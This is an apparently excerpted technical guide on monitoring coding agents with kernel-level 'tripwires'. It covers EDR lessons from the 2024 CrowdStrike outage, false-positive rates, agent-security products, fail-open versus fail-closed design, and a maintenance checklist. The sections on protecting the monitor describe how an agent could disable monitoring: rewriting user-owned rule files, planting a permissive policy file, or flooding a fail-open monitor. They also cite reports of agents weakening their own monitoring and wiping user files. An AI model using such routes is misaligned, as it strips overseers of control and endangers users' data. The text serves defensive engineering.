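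Field data suggest that independence is a poor assumption here too. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of one customer's sessions included a block, correct or not. If each call had an independent 0.4% chance of a false block, false blocks alone would affect about 10% of 26-call sessions. If the customer's sessions were usually longer, either the blocks were clustered or the customer's ordinary work triggered false blocks less often than Anthropic's did.

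Even in the same units, two false-positive rates may differ because they were measured on different workloads. Sistla and colleagues avoided this problem by running auto mode and Tether on the same harmless sessions and using the same unit for both. Auto mode wrongly stopped 35.3% of the system-administration sessions and 5.7% of the software-engineering ones. Tether wrongly stopped far fewer system-administration sessions and about as many software-engineering ones. Someone choosing between two monitors should run both on recordings of their own agents' work.

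## Keeping the tripwire working: lessons from endpoint security products

A tripwire that passes its tests can stop working later. Kernel updates can break its sensors, exceptions accumulate, and each new model behaves a little differently. Makers of EDR software have faced the same problem for years on millions of machines, and one of their failures was among the most expensive in computing history.

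### From sensor to response

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how Falcon, the security company's EDR product, works on Windows. A kernel driver loads early in startup, so malware can't start first. It records events such as new processes and changed files, and it can block some of them. Falcon's sensor stores recent events on the machine and compares new activity with patterns typical of attacks, such as a document viewer starting a shell that downloads a program. Some patterns are built into the sensor, and others arrive from CrowdStrike's servers between releases, so the company can react to a new attack without changing kernel code.

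When a pattern matches, an EDR product can block the operation, kill the process or cut the machine off from the network, and it alerts a security team.

### The outage of July 2024

In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a type of rule for detecting attacks through named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The tests didn't reveal the mismatch because every test rule had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. The first rules CrowdStrike sent to customers had the same wildcard.

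On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a specific value in field 21. The program that checks new rules also assumed 21 inputs, so it approved the rule. At the next relevant event on each machine, the sensor tried to read a value beyond the end of the list. Because the sensor ran in the kernel, the error crashed Windows instead of just the sensor.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. They included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals, and many restarted endlessly. CIO Dive reports losses of more than $5 billion for Fortune 500 companies alone. Ten days after the outage, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that Linux and macOS machines were unaffected because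 they don't use that rule file.

CrowdStrike puts each sensor release through Microsoft's certification tests, along with the rule files current at the time. The July rule file came after certification and counted as configuration, not code. Anyone who builds a tripwire should ignore that distinction, because a new rule can change what a kernel component does as much as new code can.

CrowdStrike has since added checks on the number of inputs, both when it builds the sensor and when the sensor reads them. Its automated tests now use a specific value in every field. New rules go to a test group and then to successively larger groups of machines, called deployment rings, with a waiting period after each step. Customers can also choose when and where they receive new rules.

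The rings would probably have helped most. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines first, 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Even a short wait before sending it to more machines would have been enough to reveal the fault, because the crash came at the next named-pipe event.

### What changed in Windows

After the outage, Microsoft required its security partners to release all product updates gradually, through deployment rings, and to monitor the effects. According to SecurityWeek, the partners also commit to testing their incident response procedures.

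Microsoft also began moving security software out of the kernel and into user mode, where ordinary programs run and a crash doesn't normally bring down Windows. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview of the Windows endpoint security platform for partners, and the finished version came out on 17 November 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) says security products can use the platform to monitor and block activity involving files, processes and the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. The description doesn't mention network connections, so a tripwire would probably still need a separate filter for those.

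Bitdefender and Sophos plan to ship products that use the platform by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike plans to adopt it in Falcon in early 2027. CrowdStrike describes the platform as an addition to its kernel protection, so kernel drivers won't disappear soon.

Before the release, the Windows specialist Pavel Yosifovich told CIO Dive that software in user mode learns of a new process only after it has started, which may be too late if the process is short-lived. The platform's blocking functions may solve this. A builder can check whether they do by running a test program that deletes one file and exits immediately.

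### Introducing rules without stopping work

Microsoft recommends starting its agent protection in audit mode, which records the actions it would have blocked but lets them proceed. The security team turns on audit mode for a few machines, reviews the alerts for one to two weeks, extends it to more machines and only then starts blocking.

That is about the right length of time for a tripwire too. Twenty developers each running one 200-command session per working day produce 40,000 commands in two weeks. If no command causes a false alarm, that is just enough to show the false-positive rate is below 1 in 12,000.

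The operator learns little from an audit period about the damage the tripwire would miss, because real wipes are rare. The audit also doesn't prevent the wipes that do happen, so the operator should turn on snapshots before it begins. A few rules, such as a ban on deleting the whole home directory, can block from the first day because no normal task should break them.

The usual remedy for a false alarm is an exclusion, which makes the monitor ignore some activity, but a broad exclusion can disable the protection. Ransomware detectors often raise false alarms about `rsync`, but excluding `rsync` altogether would also exempt the command that wiped `/var` and `/etc` on Akita's test machine. A safer exclusion covers one operation by one program in one folder, such as deletions by `rsync` inside `build/deploy`, and has a set review date.

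Program names can also mislead. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, studied the system calls of three coding agents for the security company Sysdig. One of them, Gemini CLI, runs inside Node, which also runs other JavaScript programs, so an operator who excludes `node` to silence alarms from a build tool may exclude the agent too. Hernández and Lo Prete therefore identify each agent by its installation path and the processes that started it.

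A tripwire also needs to limit how many alerts it sends. In one ten-second session, Hernández and Lo Prete recorded 64 program starts, while the developer received a single response. At that pace, an agent would start about 23,000 programs an hour, and a rule that was wrong about 1 in 1,000 of them would raise about 23 false alarms an hour. Microsoft marks alerts from audit mode as informational, so that analysts don't treat them as active threats, and groups related alerts into one incident. A tripwire can group its alerts too, by sending one message that lists how many files were deleted and the command responsible, instead of a message for every deletion.

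### Why EDR can miss a destructive agent

An agent's mistake lacks many of the signs that give away an intruder. The agent runs under the user's account, so it doesn't need to steal a password or gain extra privileges. It uses trusted programs such as `rm` and `git`, so there is no malicious file to recognise. The user also asked for the task. CrowdStrike (2026) acknowledges that agents' actions can look "indistinguishable from legitimate user behavior".

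When Matt Shumer's files were deleted, an EDR sensor would have recorded a development tool starting a shell and `rm` deleting files that the user owned, which happens all day on developers' computers. A ransomware detector might not have reacted either, since many of its signals depend on encryption.

EDR can also compare a program with its own past behaviour, because most programs do roughly the same things every day. Hernández and Lo Prete argue that this works poorly for agents, whose behaviour depends on the prompt. One session may only edit text, and the next may legitimately delete 30,000 packages.

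EDR is still useful when an attacker takes control of an agent. Hernández and Lo Prete point out that existing rules for data theft, privilege escalation and reverse shells (connections that give an outsider a command line) apply to agents unchanged.

### Products for coding agents in 2026

Several makers released protection for coding agents in 2026. Their descriptions include no detection or false-positive rates, so the account below relies on the makers' claims rather than measurements.

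Sysdig's rules for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI run on Falco, an open-source monitor that checks system calls and is unrelated to CrowdStrike's Falcon. According to *Runtime security for AI coding agents* (Carter, 2026), the rules flag the installation of an agent, attempts to read sensitive files, other programs' access to the agent's settings, and command-line options that weaken its protections. None of them counts deletions. The rule on command-line options might have given a useful warning before the Codex deletions in July, most of which happened in full access mode, but only if the user had turned that mode on from the command line.

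The Falco project also has an experimental tool for Claude Code called Prempti. According to Grasso's *Introducing Prempti*, it intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against rules, and allows it, denies it or asks the user. It doesn't need root access, and its default rules cover destructive commands. But like other command checks, it doesn't monitor what a program does once it is running. If an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti receives only the commands `gcc main.c -o main` and `./main`. Grasso recommends Falco's kernel sensors for deeper monitoring on Linux.

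Microsoft's Defender has a preview feature that inspects the user's prompts, the agent's tool calls and the tools' responses, but doesn't monitor the agent's processes continuously. Microsoft designed it mainly to detect prompt injection, malicious instructions hidden in something the agent reads. An agent that expands `$HOME` incorrectly has received no malicious instruction, so the feature may miss the error. Blocking began with Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, and Microsoft says Codex will follow. *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, by the independent analyst Miller (2026), calls the range of protected agents "narrow but important".

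CrowdStrike (2026) announced Falcon Guardian in September. It links an agent's prompts and tool calls to the resulting activity on the machine. A tripwire needs this link to tell a requested cleanup from a mistaken one. Falcon Guardian can also block types of agent that a company hasn't approved, and CrowdStrike says the product enforces policies through hooks inside Claude Code, Codex and other agents. However, the announcement focuses on attacks, data leaks and unapproved agents, and doesn't describe a limit on deletions or a way to restore files.

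A company that already has one of these products should keep it to defend against attacks and add its own deletion limits and snapshots. Of these products, Prempti is the closest to a tripwire for accidents, but it can't replace hooks that check the deletion itself.

### Protecting the monitor from the agent

If a monitor runs with the same permissions as the agent, the agent can switch it off. Hernández and Lo Prete make this criticism of the sandboxes and permission prompts built into coding agents. Similarly, the security consultant Jeff Tang says in CIO Dive that malware has as much opportunity to stop user-mode security software as the software has to stop the malware. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

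Some tools that monitor agents leave their own rules open to tampering by the agent. According to Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents*, Prempti runs under the user's account and keeps custom rules in the user's home folder. The agent normally runs under the same account, so a script it writes could change those rules. Prempti's default rules check for attempts to tamper with hooks and sandboxes, but they can inspect only the tool call that starts the script.

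A Microsoft governance plugin for the coding agent OpenCode has a strict default policy, but it first looks for a policy file in the working directory. Unless something else protects that location, an agent that can edit the project could put a permissive policy there for the next session. The operator can avoid this by setting an environment variable, which takes priority, to the path of a policy file that the agent can't write.

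In Microsoft Defender, tamper protection prevents unauthorised changes to the setting for agents. On Linux, a builder can get much of the same protection by running the monitor as a system service and giving the agent an ordinary account without `sudo`, the command that grants root access.

### When the monitor doesn't answer

A monitor can crash, lose its connection to a model or take too long. The builder has to choose beforehand whether the system will let the agent's actions proceed in the meantime (fail open) or block them (fail closed).

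*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes AgenticRV, a system that holds an agent's action while one or more monitors check it. Each monitor has a deadline. If a required verdict hasn't arrived by then, AgenticRV applies the fallback the operator chose, and a late verdict can't change the decision.

Suppose the monitor's deadline is five seconds, and an agent repairing a server asks to delete a cloud volume. The monitor returns "reject" after eight seconds. If the system fails open, it allowed the request at the deadline and the volume is already gone. If it fails closed, it refused the request at the deadline, and the agent can ask again when the monitor has recovered.

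Now suppose the agent asks to reformat source files in a staged folder, and the monitor is just as slow. Failing open does little harm because the user can still discard the changes, while failing closed would interrupt harmless work for no real gain in safety.

The cost rule for thresholds also applies to deciding whether to block the agent while the monitor is down. If the monitor is down for 30 minutes, in which the agent would run 100 commands, and 1 command in 10,000 is destructive, the chance of damage is about 1%. Blocking the agent wastes 30 minutes of work, so it is worthwhile only if the damage would be worse than losing 50 hours of work. Losing files that have a recent snapshot would be much less serious than that, while losing a company's live database would probably be far worse.

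This calculation assumes that the monitor fails at random. If an agent or attacker can make the monitor fail, for instance by flooding it with events, they can bypass a system that fails open. Irreversible operations should therefore fail closed. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex fail closed for every action that needs approval from their permission monitors.

Failing closed requires a sensor that can hold an operation, which rules out tracepoints. Linux's other sensors differ in what happens when the monitor stops. If a fanotify listener exits, the kernel allows the accesses that were waiting for an answer, whereas calls waiting on a seccomp supervisor fail if it exits. eBPF programs can stay attached after the monitor crashes if it has pinned them in the kernel, so fixed rules can keep working while the model that judges harder cases is unavailable.

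Missing events can be as harmful as a missing verdict. In one of Ferrando's tests, an agent was allowed to send a report about an incident only after someone had approved that incident. With complete information, AgenticRV blocked all six unsafe reports and allowed both legitimate ones. When the monitor no longer received the approvals, it also blocked the two legitimate reports. When it received every event but couldn't tell which incident each belonged to, it let one unsafe report through because it accepted an approval for a different incident. The test used eight scripted requests, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't give an error rate.

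AgenticRV marks a monitor as out of step when it has missed events, so that it doesn't silently rely on old information. A tripwire needs a similar safeguard after a restart, because it may have lost its count of deletions and its record of which processes have read a secret. It should either save this information outside the agent's reach or end the session and start a new one.

### A maintenance checklist

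1. Keep privileges separate. The monitor should run under an account that the agent can't use, and the agent shouldn't be able to stop the service, load kernel programs or move its processes to another cgroup. The rule against opening Docker's socket matters here too, because that socket can give the agent root access.

2. Keep every setting out of the agent's reach. This includes the rules, the exclusions, the logs, the script that starts the monitor and the environment variables it reads. The best check is to open a shell with the agent's permissions and try to change each one.

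3. Count lost events. The monitor should report every buffer overflow and every gap in its event numbers. Silence is also a warning, because an agent that is running commands can't produce zero process starts. For companies with many machines, Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) describes a dashboard that lists computers whose protection has stopped communicating or is out of date.

4. Test each update before it reaches everyone. A new kernel version may rename or remove the functions that kprobes hook. An update to the agent can cause trouble as well, for instance by changing the installation path that the monitor uses to recognise it. The launcher should confirm that every required hook is attached before it starts the agent. New rules should go to one or two machines first, with a quick way to return to the old ones.

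5. Run regular drills. Falco provides a health command for Prempti that sends an artificial event through the whole system and expects the answer "allow". That confirms that the parts are connected, but a monitor that allowed everything would also pass. A drill for a tripwire should include something it must refuse. For example, a script in the agent's cgroup can try to delete 300 disposable files that count towards the limit of 200. The drill succeeds if 199 files disappear, the script stops, the right person receives the alert and the restore brings all 199 back. It is worth repeating every month and after each update, sometimes with the judging model switched off to test the fallback.
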